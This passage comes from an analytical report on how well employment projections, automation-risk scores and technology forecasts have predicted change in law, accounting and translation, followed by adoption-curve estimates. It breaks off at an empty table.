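| Measure | 2004–14 | 2014–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Projected average growth | 13.0% | 6.5% |
| Actual average growth | 3.4% | 12.9% |
| Growth or decline correctly projected | 82% | 86% |
| Error on detailed occupations: bureau | 13.6 | 19.6 |
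| Error on detailed occupations: naive model | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The growth projections were far too high in one decade and far too low in the next. The recession of 2007–09 depressed employment in 2014, and the recovery then raised it. Compounded over both decades, the bureau's projections gave growth of about 20%, and actual growth was about 17%. The errors therefore come mostly from the timing of recessions and are weak evidence about technology.

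Getting the direction right 86% of the time is only slightly better than predicting growth for every group. That would have been right 82% of the time, because only four of the 22 major occupational groups shrank between 2014 and 2024.

The last two rows are a better test because they compare shares of total employment, which recessions affect less. The naive model assumes that every occupation keeps its share. The score is the sum of the errors in all the shares, in percentage points, so lower is better. Each misplaced job counts twice, once in the occupation with too many and once in the one with too few, so an error of 19.6 means that about 9.8% of jobs were in a different occupation from the one projected, compared with about 10.6% for the naive model. The bureau's research on individual occupations reduced the share of misplaced jobs by less than one percentage point. Changes in how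 the government classifies occupations also add to both errors.

The naive model predicted legal occupations' share of employment slightly better than the bureau did. The bureau missed by 0.01 percentage points, or roughly 17,000 of 1.4 million legal jobs. The naive model's error rounded to zero, which means that legal jobs made up almost exactly the same share of American employment in 2024 as in 2014. In 2015, 35% of the law firm leaders in Altman Weil's survey could envision a computer replacing first-year associates by 2025.

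### Projected and actual jobs, 2008 to 2018

In an article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Handel (2022) identified 27 occupations that well-known books and papers on automation had used as examples of threatened jobs. He compared the bureau's job projections for these occupations with what happened. Four of the 27 are in the professions covered here or involve working alongside them.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2008 | Projected growth | Actual growth |
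|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 50,900 | 22.2% | 49.4% |
| Lawyers | 759,200 | 13.0% | 8.5% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 301,500 | 26.3% | 13.7% |
| Tax preparers | 95,800 | 2.9% | −9.7% |
| All occupations | 150.9 million | 10.1% | 6.6% |

The recession explains part of the shortfall for lawyers and paralegals, since total employment also grew more slowly than projected. The bureau's projections of each occupation's share of all jobs were closer than the naive model's for translators, lawyers and tax preparers, but not for paralegals. Most surprisingly, the number of translation jobs rose by half in the decade when Google Translate became a phone app.

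Employment records show no decline in tax preparation firms until many years after tax software such as TurboTax became successful. The number of jobs, which peaks every February, rose from 163,000 in February 2001 to 238,000 in February 2009, while the software was widely on sale, and then fell to 167,000 by 2019. The annual average fell by only 14% after 2009, compared with 30% for the February peak, so most of the lost jobs were seasonal. That fits the idea that software took over simple returns, but Handel leaves open whether employment had merely returned to its earlier level or had begun a long decline.

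### Lawyers and paralegals since 2018

In its 2019–29 projections, the bureau expected 846,300 lawyers and 373,100 paralegals by 2029. Both occupations had passed those totals by 2024, with 864,800 and 376,200 jobs. The 2008–18 projections were too high for both occupations and the later ones now look too low, so adjusting every projection in the same direction would not correct them.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 4% more lawyers in 2034 than in 2024 but almost no growth for paralegals. Its *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* gives AI as one reason, because AI should speed up research and document preparation. Paralegal employment had grown by 11% in the previous five years, so the projection departs from the trend and will be a useful test. For legal occupations as a whole, the bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts growth of 2.9% by 2035, slightly below the 3.5% for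 all jobs.

Employment in the legal industry as a whole has grown more slowly than the number of lawyers. The industry had just under 1.18 million jobs at its peak in May 2007, according to Best Law Firms' *Hiring for Legal Jobs Is Setting Records. Will the Surge Continue?*. FindLaw's total for July 2026 is only about 6% higher, while total American employment has grown by about 13% since 2007. The numbers of lawyers and paralegals have at least kept pace with the economy since 2008, so the number of other staff has probably lagged behind. The bureau expects the number of legal secretaries to fall by 5.8% between 2024 and 2034.

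### The translator projections

| Period | Jobs at the start | Projected growth | Change so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–18 | 50,900 | 22% | +49% (final) |
| 2016–26 | 68,200 | 18% | +8% by 2025 |
| 2019–29 | 77,400 | 20% | −5% by 2025 |
| 2024–34 | 75,300 | 2% | −2% by 2025 |
| 2025–35 | 73,900 | 2% | None yet |

The 2016–26 figures come from Slator, a translation industry news site, and the rest come from the bureau. The 2016 projection ends this year and will almost certainly prove too high, since the number of jobs would have to rise by 9% in one year to reach 80,300. To meet the 2019 projection, the number would have to rise by 26% in four years.

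The bureau projected too little growth for translators while their numbers were rising quickly and too much once growth stopped. It cut its projection to 2% only after employment had begun to fall. Any method that assumes change will continue at its past pace fails in this way when the pace changes. Frey and Osborne, whose risk scores are described below, had complained that the bureau's projections lag behind technology. The employment record for translators supports their complaint, but the record for lawyers and paralegals does not.

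Freelancers account for nearly all the recent job losses among translators and interpreters. Slator reported in 2025 that the occupation had 78,300 jobs in 2023, and that 32% of those workers were self-employed. Two years later it had 73,900 jobs, with 28% self-employed. These figures imply that the number of self-employed workers fell from about 25,000 to 21,000, while the number of employees stayed at about 53,000. The split is approximate because the percentages are rounded, but it fits translators' accounts of losing assignments rather than being laid off, and it means that payroll data alone would have missed the decline.

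The latest projection may be too high again. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects continued growth partly because, it says, computers can't yet match human translators in most cases. The results of the 2025 WMT contest had already made that doubtful for everyday text. The bureau's other reasons are stronger, particularly the demand for sign-language interpreters on video calls, which text translation software can't meet.

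### How often occupations shrink by a quarter or a half

Handel also followed 669 American occupations from 1999 to 2018 to find out how common large declines are. About 15% shrank by a quarter or more per decade, and 3% (21 occupations) shrank by half or more. Those 21 accounted for only 1% of all jobs in 1999.

These base rates cover declines from every cause, including foreign competition and offshoring, so the share of occupations that technology alone shrank by a quarter must be lower. In most of the occupations with the worst losses, older technology had been replacing workers for years. The number of telephone operators fell by 90% over the 19 years, and the number of word processors and typists by 80%.

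Large occupations were less likely than small ones to shrink sharply. Among occupations with more than 250,000 workers in 1999, 5% of jobs were in ones that later shrank by a quarter or more per decade, compared with 13% among occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers. A predicted loss of a quarter of jobs in ten years is therefore less unusual, by past standards, for translators, a smaller occupation, than for lawyers or accountants.

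All of this happened before generative AI. Judging by the base rates, a predicted collapse would be rare, but it is still possible if the new tools do more kinds of work than the old ones did.

### How Frey and Osborne scored 702 occupations

The most famous automation-risk scores come from a 2013 Oxford paper, *The Future of Employment*, by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, who later studied Google Translate's effect on translators, and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne. They built the scores in four steps:

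1. They took descriptions of 702 occupations from O*NET, a US government database that rates how much each job requires of various abilities.
2. With other machine-learning researchers, they labeled 70 of the occupations by hand as automatable or not. The test was whether computers could do all of the job's tasks, given enough data.
3. They chose nine O*NET ratings for abilities that computers lacked, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion.
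4. A program learned from the 70 labeled jobs how the ratings related to the labels, and then calculated a probability for every occupation.

"The Future of Employment" found that 47% of American jobs were in occupations with a score above 70%, which it called high risk. Accountants and auditors scored 94%. This score means that accountants' ratings resemble those of the jobs that the researchers had labeled automatable. It doesn't mean that 94% of accountants will lose their jobs, or that there is a 94% chance of this happening by a certain year. If the researchers were wrong about what computers would be able to do, their mistake carried over into the scores.

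Frey and Osborne were vague about timing, writing that the high-risk jobs might be automatable over "perhaps a decade or two". Even the shorter period did not end until 2023. They were estimating which jobs could be automated, and said they were not trying to estimate how many actually would be. Handel treats their claim as a forecast that 47% of jobs would disappear between 2010 and 2030. Many readers took it that way, but the paper claimed much less. As a forecast of displacement, it is failing badly, because total American employment has grown from 142 million in 2010 to 170 million.

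### The scores and employment since

The table lists the scores beside the job counts. The earlier count for accountants is from 2014, and the latest for tax preparers is from 2019.

| Occupation | Score | Earlier count | Latest count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax preparers | 99% | 95,800 (2008) | 88,400 (2019) | −8% |
| Accountants and auditors | 94% | 1.33 million (2014) | 1.58 million (2024) | +19% |
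| Paralegals and legal assistants | 94% | 301,500 (2008) | 376,200 (2024) | +25% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 50,900 (2008) | 73,900 (2025) | +45% |
| Lawyers | 3.5% | 759,200 (2008) | 864,800 (2024) | +14% |

Employment of paralegals and accountants, who had nearly the highest possible automation-risk scores, grew faster than total employment. Employment of lawyers, who were rated almost completely safe, grew about as fast as total employment. Translators had a middling score, and their employment grew fastest over the whole period but is now falling. Only employment of tax preparers changed roughly as the scores suggested.

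Five occupations are too few to judge a method used to score 702. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago looked at 73 occupations and found that those with high scores lost an average of 2.6% of their jobs between 2019 and 2024, while those with moderate scores lost 6.3% and those with low scores gained 1.9%.

These averages give every occupation equal weight, so one outlier can move them a lot. The 36 high-risk occupations include fashion and other models, whose numbers more than doubled. Without them, the high-risk average is a loss of about 6.4%. The low-risk group includes a fall of 79% for "Surgical Assistants/Physician Assistants", which is almost certainly an error from matching two different occupations. Physician assistants are among the fastest-growing jobs in the bureau's projections. Without that entry, the low-risk average is a gain of about 6.4%. The scores therefore seem to have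 separated growing occupations from shrinking ones better than the published averages suggest.

A larger study had a similar result. In 2021, Georgieff and Milanez published a study of jobs in 21 countries from 2012 onward for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They used later risk scores that built on Frey and Osborne's approach. Employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and by 18% in low-risk ones. It grew in every country, and faster in those that started with more high-risk jobs.

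Together, these checks suggest that risk scores help somewhat in predicting which occupations will grow more slowly, but very little in predicting how many jobs will disappear. However, routine jobs have been declining for decades, partly because of offshoring, so a score that picks out routine work would predict some of the slower growth even if no new technology arrived.

Newer scores rank the occupations differently. The Chicago Fed also used a 2025 set based on conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Writing, programming and customer service score high in this set, although Frey and Osborne had rated many such jobs as fairly safe. The highest-scoring occupations still grew overall between 2019 and 2024, but ChatGPT did not exist for the first three of those years.

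The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now publishes its own ranking, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). According to TechInformed, the ranking combines three estimates of what AI could do with two records of what people use it for, and puts 206 occupations in the top category. The bureau warns readers not to treat the categories as forecasts of employment or adoption. Its own employment projections vary within the top category, where it expects 5% fewer customer service representatives by 2035 but almost 4% more web developers.

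### A British forecast with the wrong date

People who retell automation-risk estimates sometimes add or change a deadline. In 2016 the consultancy Deloitte estimated that 114,000 British legal jobs had a high chance of being automated within 20 years. Later accounts have quoted this as a prediction that the jobs would be gone by 2020. That prediction failed, but the period Deloitte actually gave runs until 2036. Even then, a count of lawyers won't show whether the estimate was right, because firms may have hired people for other tasks.

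### Bookkeepers, accountants and the spreadsheet

When software makes a service cheaper, customers may buy more of it, and the extra work can exceed the hours the software saves. The electronic spreadsheet, first sold in 1979, is the standard example. Before then, changing one figure in a company's budget meant recalculating every total that depended on it, by hand or with a calculator.

In an invented example, a budget forecast takes 20 hours of a clerk's time at $10 an hour and 5 hours of an accountant's time at $40 an hour, so it costs $400. A spreadsheet cuts each person's time to 4 hours and the cost to $200. Companies that used to order 1,000 forecasts a year now order 2,000, because they can afford to check what would happen if sales fell or interest rates rose.

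| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 1,000 | 2,000 | +100% |
| Clerks' hours | 20,000 | 8,000 | −60% |
| Accountants' hours | 5,000 | 8,000 | +60% |

The same software and the same rise in demand reduce one job and increase the other. What matters is how much of each worker's time the software saves. If it saves a share *s* of the hours, demand has to grow by a factor of

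$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

to keep total hours level. The spreadsheet saves the accountants 20%, so a rise in demand of a quarter is enough for them. It saves the clerks 80%, so demand would have to grow fivefold.

NPR's Planet Money reported in 2015 that the United States had lost about 400,000 jobs for bookkeeping and accounting clerks since 1980 and gained about 600,000 for accountants. Spreadsheets don't account for all of either change, because the economy more than doubled over the same period and other accounting software replaced much of the clerks' work. There is some sign that demand rose in the early years, since employment at firms that sell bookkeeping and similar services grew from 278,700 in 1987 to 313,800 in 1989, according to FRED, a database of economic statistics.

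The decline in clerks was also slow. In 2025, more than four decades after the first spreadsheet, the United States still had 1,532,400 bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks, almost as many as accountants and auditors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* projects that the number of clerks will fall 6% by 2035, while the bureau expects the number of accountants to grow 5% between 2024 and 2034.

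Whether accountants will benefit as much from AI as they did from the spreadsheet depends on how much of their time it saves and how much demand for accounting rises. They gained from the spreadsheet because it saved them so little time compared with the clerks. If AI saved 20% of their hours, a modest rise in demand would again be enough to protect their jobs. If it saved 80%, they would be in the clerks' position, and companies would have to buy five times as much accounting to keep them all employed.

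## How often technology forecasts come true

Only a few dozen predictions about law, accounting, radiology and translation are exact enough to score, which is too few for a reliable base rate. Researchers have scored much larger collections of forecasts about technology in general and found success rates from 10% to 76%. The rates vary largely because the researchers used different definitions of success.

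### The scored collections

The best-known list of technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. They named 100 innovations as very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) similarly found that fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in those years had come true or were coming true.

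*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the predicted wait, early or late. For a forecast made in 1990, that meant between 1997 and 2003 if the predicted year was 2000, and between 2011 and 2029 if it was 2020. Carie Mullins, a member of that team, later applied the same rule to 435 forecasts from 16 documents in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). These forecasts were all made at least ten years ahead, and some were about population, energy and the economy.

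*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 predictions about 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a war novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, and could give partial credit. A technology counted as existing if, in any country, it had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. The paper also describes a 1981 exercise that predicted whether each of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right, a result that tossing a coin would match or beat about one time in twenty.

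The largest collection of technology forecasts comes from Japan, where the government has run a Delphi survey about every five years since 1971. Each survey asks thousands of experts when hundreds of developments will occur over the next 30 years. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports how expert panels in 2009 judged the first five surveys. The Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research body, published two further sets of results in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) and *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023).

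| Source | Forecasts scored | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Americans' predictions, 1890–1940 | Came true or was coming true | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 innovations, listed in 1967 | Reviewers judged it good and timely | Under 50% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | Happened within 30% of the predicted wait | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
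| Mullins | 435 forecasts, 10 or more years ahead | Same rule, or within the forecaster's own range | 35% (technology only: 37%) |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, for 2020 | A working system existed | 76% |
| Kott and Perconti | 18 developments in mental health care, for 2011 | Happened or didn't, as predicted | 72% |
| Yokoo | About 4,300 topics, surveys of 1971–92 | At least partly realized by 2009 | About 70% |
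| Institute for Future Engineering, 2011 | 1,149 topics, survey of 1992 | Fully realized after about 20 years | 10% |
| Institute for Future Engineering, 2023 | 1,596 topics, surveys of 1992–2001 | At least partly realized | About 70% |

### Why the rates differ

The success rate depends most on whether partly realized forecasts count. About 20 years after the 1992 survey, the panels considered 10% of its topics fully realized and another 58% partly realized, so the rate is either 10% or 68%. Some of the "partly realized" ratings were generous. The 1992 respondents had expected AI that mimics human thought by 2017, and the panel rated this partly realized at the end of 2009, three years before a deep-learning system won the ImageNet image-recognition contest.

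The Japanese panels also didn't compare the predicted year with the actual one. Yokoo explains that it was often hard to say exactly when a development had occurred. A topic expected in 1980 that arrived in 2008 therefore counts as a success in the Japanese figures but a failure under the 30% rule. In Mullins's data, after she removed 12 extreme cases, 56% of the predicted events had happened by the time she checked, but only 36% had happened within the window.

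Vague forecasts also distort the results, because most of them never enter the sample. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a 2012 study in which Mullins's team extracted 2,279 forecasts and could verify only 1,055. Nobody knows whether the rest were more or less accurate. The forecasts that are included may still be ambiguous. Experts surveyed for a 1964 report by the RAND Corporation expected soldiers to have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. The bazooka had been in use since 1942, so they must have meant something else, but a reader can't tell what.

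Forecasts about information technology have been more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. Albright's reviewers approved about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication, and fewer than about half in every other field. Kott and Perconti found 87% accuracy for sensing, command systems and electronic warfare, against 65% for weapons, vehicles and armor. Albright attributes the difference to steady trends in computing, which by 1967 had been getting cheaper and more powerful for years, so forecasters could extrapolate. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, adds that extrapolating from past progress in 1966 would have overestimated change in materials, transport and medicine, and underestimated it in electronics.

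This is mildly encouraging, but only for forecasts of what legal or translation software will be able to do. Wise found that predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and forecasts of adoption and job losses are predictions about effects.

The evidence on longer horizons conflicts. Fye and colleagues found that success fell from 38% to 14% once forecasts looked more than ten years ahead. Mullins found no decline, with 34% success at ten years and 36% beyond twenty. Her documents were chosen for their rigor, which may have helped, but the 30% rule also becomes more lenient as the horizon grows. Mullins estimated the success rate of random guessing by assuming that an event could fall anywhere in a 59-year span. A guess about an event ten years away then has a six-year window and succeeds about 10% of the time, while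 a guess at thirty years has an 18-year window and succeeds about 31% of the time. A success rate of about 35% is therefore much more impressive for the shorter forecasts.

### Early and late errors

Fye et al. and Mullins both concluded that forecasters were as likely to expect an event later than it happened as earlier. This seems to contradict the popular view that technology forecasts are far too optimistic. Odlyzko accepts that view in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, with exceptions such as computers and mobile phones.

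The two findings are compatible, because a researcher can calculate an error in years only for an event that has happened. In Mullins's data, the events that happened came about a year earlier than predicted on average, but 187 of the 423 forecasts had not come true. Some of these were forecasts of quantities, such as a country's economic output in a given year, for which "late" means little. The others were overdue, and including them would make the forecasts look more optimistic overall.

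Some Japanese forecasts have been overdue for decades. In 1977 the experts expected a practical way to stop cancer from spreading through the body by 1993. By 1992 they expected one in 2007 or 2011, depending on the panel. In the ninth survey, published in 2010, they put general clinical use at 2032. Respondents also forecast a traffic control system for large cities, first for 1983, then for 1996, and then for a later date.

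Other developments arrived earlier than the experts predicted. In the fifth survey, they expected 46 life-science topics to be realized after 2010, but the panels judged 29 at least partly realized by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two topics in each field came early. Respondents to the sixth survey predicted that livestock would be cloned from an adult animal's cells in 2015, but scientists announced Dolly the sheep shortly after the experts filled in the questionnaire. Yokoo blames the Delphi method, which reports the median answer and so hides the answers of the few respondents who see a breakthrough coming.

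These success rates leave out technologies that nobody predicted, which Kott and Perconti consider the most serious weakness of such studies, including their own. AI is an example. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), of the institute that runs the Japanese surveys, searched every survey since 1987 for topics that mention AI. They found 14 in 1992, one in 2005, none in 2010, just before deep learning took off, and 44 in 2025. The newer topics include automated first diagnosis for family doctors (2015) and the drafting of legal documents (2019), but the published checks of forecasts stop at the 2001 survey. None of the 122 topics they found is about translation, although the search would have missed any that described translation software without calling it AI.

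### Whether experts forecast better

Expertise has helped less than most people would expect. Wise found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular field. Fye and colleagues, however, found that events predicted by experts were the most likely to happen eventually, while forecasts based on numerical trends were best at getting the date right.

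Mullins's later study supports the second half of that finding but not the first. Forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time, and those from expert panels 16%. Only a third of the events the experts predicted had happened, compared with two-thirds of those predicted from trends. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND report, so the expert results mostly reflect one group on one occasion.

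Mullins also says that every method she studied beat random guessing, but her numbers don't support this. She put the success rate of guessing at 21%, and that of the expert panels at 17% after removing the extreme cases. Her statistical test could only have shown that the experts did worse than guessing, so its failure to show this is not evidence that they did better. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, finds its model of random guessing unconvincing, and no other baseline was available. He adds that few forecasters had much reason to be careful, since even the most prominent long-range studies seem to have had no plan for checking their accuracy.

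Predictions of human-level AI show little sign of expertise either. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 dated predictions of when it would arrive. More than a third of the forecasters put it 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were writing in. The experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts and those of earlier predictions that had already failed. Most of the predictions were not yet due, so Armstrong and Sotala could not score them as Mullins did.

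The software engineer Dan Luu reviewed the records of well-known futurists and found that the relatively accurate ones had deep knowledge of their subject. Such knowledge may be a better guide to accuracy than job titles, since a panel of "experts" can include many people who know little about the question. Forecasters' own estimates of their accuracy deserve less trust than outside reviews. The futurist Hines reports that he and his colleagues were about 67% accurate and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78%. Both figures are far above what Albright's outside reviewers gave Kahn and Wiener.

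### AI researchers' dates

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. For each milestone, Grace's team reported the median year by which the researchers thought it had a 50% chance of being reached. Three of these dates can now be compared with what happened.

| Milestone | Median date given in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | 2022 | Not reached by then |
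| Translate most text as well as a fluent speaker with no training in translation | 2024 | Reached at about that time |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | Reached by 2023 |

The survey's translation forecast was good. The 2025 WMT results used professional translation as their standard, which is higher than the survey's fluent amateur, so AI systems had probably matched the amateur by 2024. The researchers expected AI to write good essays about three years later than it did. Their laundry forecast was too early, which fits the older finding that people forecast physical technology less well than information technology.

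The researchers have since moved their more distant dates closer. Their median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from about 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. Such a large shift, just after the release of ChatGPT, suggests that many of them thought their earlier dates were too late. But their answers depend heavily on the wording. When they were asked in 2023 when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, their median was 2116. A respondent who took both questions literally should have given similar dates, so neither date is a good basis for planning.

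### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran a tournament that compared the forecasts of AI specialists with those of superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. Both groups estimated how high AI would score on three tests by mid-2025, and whether by then it would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

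| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results were better than either group had thought likely. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the specialists' was 0.84. The specialists were more accurate on every question, so knowledge of the field helped here, but they were still badly wrong. The superforecasters may have relied on past rates of progress, which is usually sensible but works poorly when progress speeds up.

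Four questions are a small sample, and their outcomes are related, since a single advance in language models could raise all three test scores and help with the Olympiad. But the forecasters overestimated progress in making clean hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

Forecasts about the AI industry have also erred in the opposite direction, by expecting events too soon. State of AI Report's *Predictions* grades the annual report's forecasts for the following twelve months. In 2023 its writers predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training one model. They marked this as a miss a year later, though it has since come true. One of their bolder forecasts about capability did come true within its year, when the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its open model had beaten OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning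 tests. The writers choose and grade their own questions, so their record is weaker evidence than the tournament's.

### Whether adoption forecasts err the other way

Many people now believe that AI develops capabilities sooner than forecasters expect but is adopted later. Some scored forecasts support the claim about capabilities. Of the seven results from the survey and the tournament, five came earlier than forecasters expected, one came about on time and one came late. The claim holds for mathematics, exams and writing between 2016 and 2025, but not for Hinton's forecast about radiology. It may stop holding now that forecasters have moved their dates earlier.

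The evidence for the second half covers more years but is much less systematic. None of the large collections separates adoption from capability. Kott and Perconti scored only whether a system existed, because armies often don't deploy a new weapon until they need it. Requiring routine use could only have lowered their 76%. Kay notes that automated grocery and department stores, which were on Kahn and Wiener's list, were technically feasible but that people didn't want them. The Japanese panels also attributed some failures to cost, social obstacles or lack of demand. One was a 1987 forecast that electronic newspapers sent by broadcast would be widely used by 2001. People did start reading news on screens, but over the internet.

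TechCast, a project that asks experts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialized countries, has the closest thing to a scored collection of adoption forecasts. Kott and Perconti cite its average errors as "+3/-1 years" for forecasts ten years ahead. Those errors are small, but TechCast's own team published the figure, and the outcomes seem to be based on experts' opinions of whether adoption had reached 30% rather than on usage records.

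Within the four professions, Judge Peck's forecast about predictive coding and Remus and Levy's five-year assumption about legal software both put adoption too early. The technology executives whom the World Economic Forum surveyed in 2015 also expected adoption too early, though mostly of consumer products. These forecasts may not be typical. Someone who expects lawyers to ignore a new tool for ten years has little reason to publish a dated forecast, so a researcher who collects published forecasts will find mostly optimistic ones. Wise did find predictions of no change, and they were no more accurate than predictions of change.

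## How long adoption takes

Economists have measured how long many technologies take to spread. Their work helps in judging whether a five-year forecast, such as Judge Peck's for predictive coding, allows too little time.

### The S-shaped curve

The share of people who use a new technology tends to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches fitted a curve of this shape to the spread of hybrid corn among farmers in the American Midwest. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, describe two kinds of explanation. In one, people learn from existing users, so growth is slow when there are few users to learn from and again when few non-users are left. In the other, potential users differ in ways such as size and skills, and those with the most to gain adopt the technology first.

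The usual formula for the curve is the logistic:

$$y(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

Here *y* is the share using the technology in year *t*, *K* is the ceiling that the share approaches, *r* is the growth rate, and *t*₀ is the year when use reaches half the ceiling. If everyone will eventually use the technology, *K* is 1, and the odds of being a user, *y*/(1 − *y*), grow at the constant rate *r*. The odds are 1 to 9 when 10% use it and 9 to 1 when 90% do, so they have to grow 81-fold in between. The time this takes is

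$$T = \frac{\ln 81}{r} \approx \frac{4.4}{r}$$

The share of Medicare screening mammograms using computer-aided detection rose from 4.8% in 2001 to 74% in 2008. The odds of use rose from 0.05 to 2.85, a logistic growth rate of 0.58 a year. At that rate, adoption takes about 7.6 years (4.4 divided by 0.58) to go from 10% to 90%.

The same calculation gives an absurd result for predictive coding, which would take about 147 years to go from 10% to 90% use. Routine use in the eDiscovery Today surveys was 31.1% in 2021 and 34.4% in 2026, which gives a growth rate of 0.03 a year. This means that use has roughly levelled off and that the assumed ceiling of 100% is probably wrong. A curve with a ceiling of 36% passes through the same two points and takes only 18 years to go from 10% to 90% of that ceiling.

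Two points are not enough to determine which ceiling is right, and the dip to 25.9% in 2022 fits neither curve. But when a third of a profession uses a tool, a forecaster can't assume that the other two-thirds will adopt it. For example, lawyers with small cases may never have a good reason to use predictive coding.

### How long technologies take to reach a country

Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) gives the best-known general estimate. Using two centuries of data on 15 technologies in 166 countries, they found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and that newer technologies spread faster. Fink and colleagues at the UN's intellectual property agency extended this research to 31 technologies and got an average of 41 years.

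These lags measure the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, and the researchers infer the arrival date from the shape of the later growth in use. The lags don't measure how long most people there took to start using the technology, so adding 45 years to a forecast about law firms would be a mistake.

| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
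| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

In rich countries, the lag shrank by about 0.7% for each year later that a technology was invented, which would halve it in a century. Some of this decline comes from how Fink and colleagues set up the comparison. They date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway but electric cars from a General Motors prototype. Their figures for mobile networks count everyone a network covers, whether or not they use it. A technology launched in 2009 also can't have a measured lag of 40 years yet, even if it spreads that slowly.

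Data on American households avoid some of these problems. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* fitted a trend to the adoption of technologies such as electricity and the microwave oven, and found that the time to reach 70% of households fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. The time to reach the first 10% did not fall. Adoption times have probably shortened, at least for consumer products that people end up wanting, but these figures exaggerate the change because the trend leaves out technologies that never reached 70%.

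How soon people adopt a technology is separate from how much they use it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, while falling further behind in how much they used them. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that the logistic curve no longer fits once researchers count intensity of use. The formula above therefore suits the share of lawyers who use a tool better than the share of legal work they do with it.

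### Why factories gained so late from electric motors

A 1990 paper on the dynamo and the computer by the economic historian Paul David made factory electrification the standard example of slow adoption. Electric motors supplied just over half the power in American factories in 1919, almost four decades after the first power stations opened. By 1929 they supplied nearly 80%, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999). For about thirty years before 1919, fact
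 output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labor and capital used to produce it. In the 1920s it grew more than 5% a year faster.

David blamed the delay largely on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants", as quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. At first, owners often just added electric motors that each turned a section of shaft for a group of machines. This saved some energy but kept the old building and order of work.

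The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor. The walls no longer had to support the shafts, so owners could put up lighter, single-story buildings. They could also place machines in the order materials moved and change one department without stopping the whole plant. These changes made sense only for a new factory, and many owners waited until the investment boom of the 1920s to build one. David and Wright add that electricity had become cheaper and that industrial wages had risen by 50% to 70% relative to prices in general, so motors alone did not cause the gains.

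A law firm doesn't have to replace its building to use new software, so the cost of rebuilding should matter less in the professions. Firms still have to reorganize their work, as iKang did when it moved most of its image reading to regional centers.

### Dates for the four professions

The table uses the best-dated tool or tools in each profession. A dash marks a gap in the evidence.

| Tool | First demonstration | First product | Official approval | A third of users | Most users |
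|---|---|---|---|---|---|
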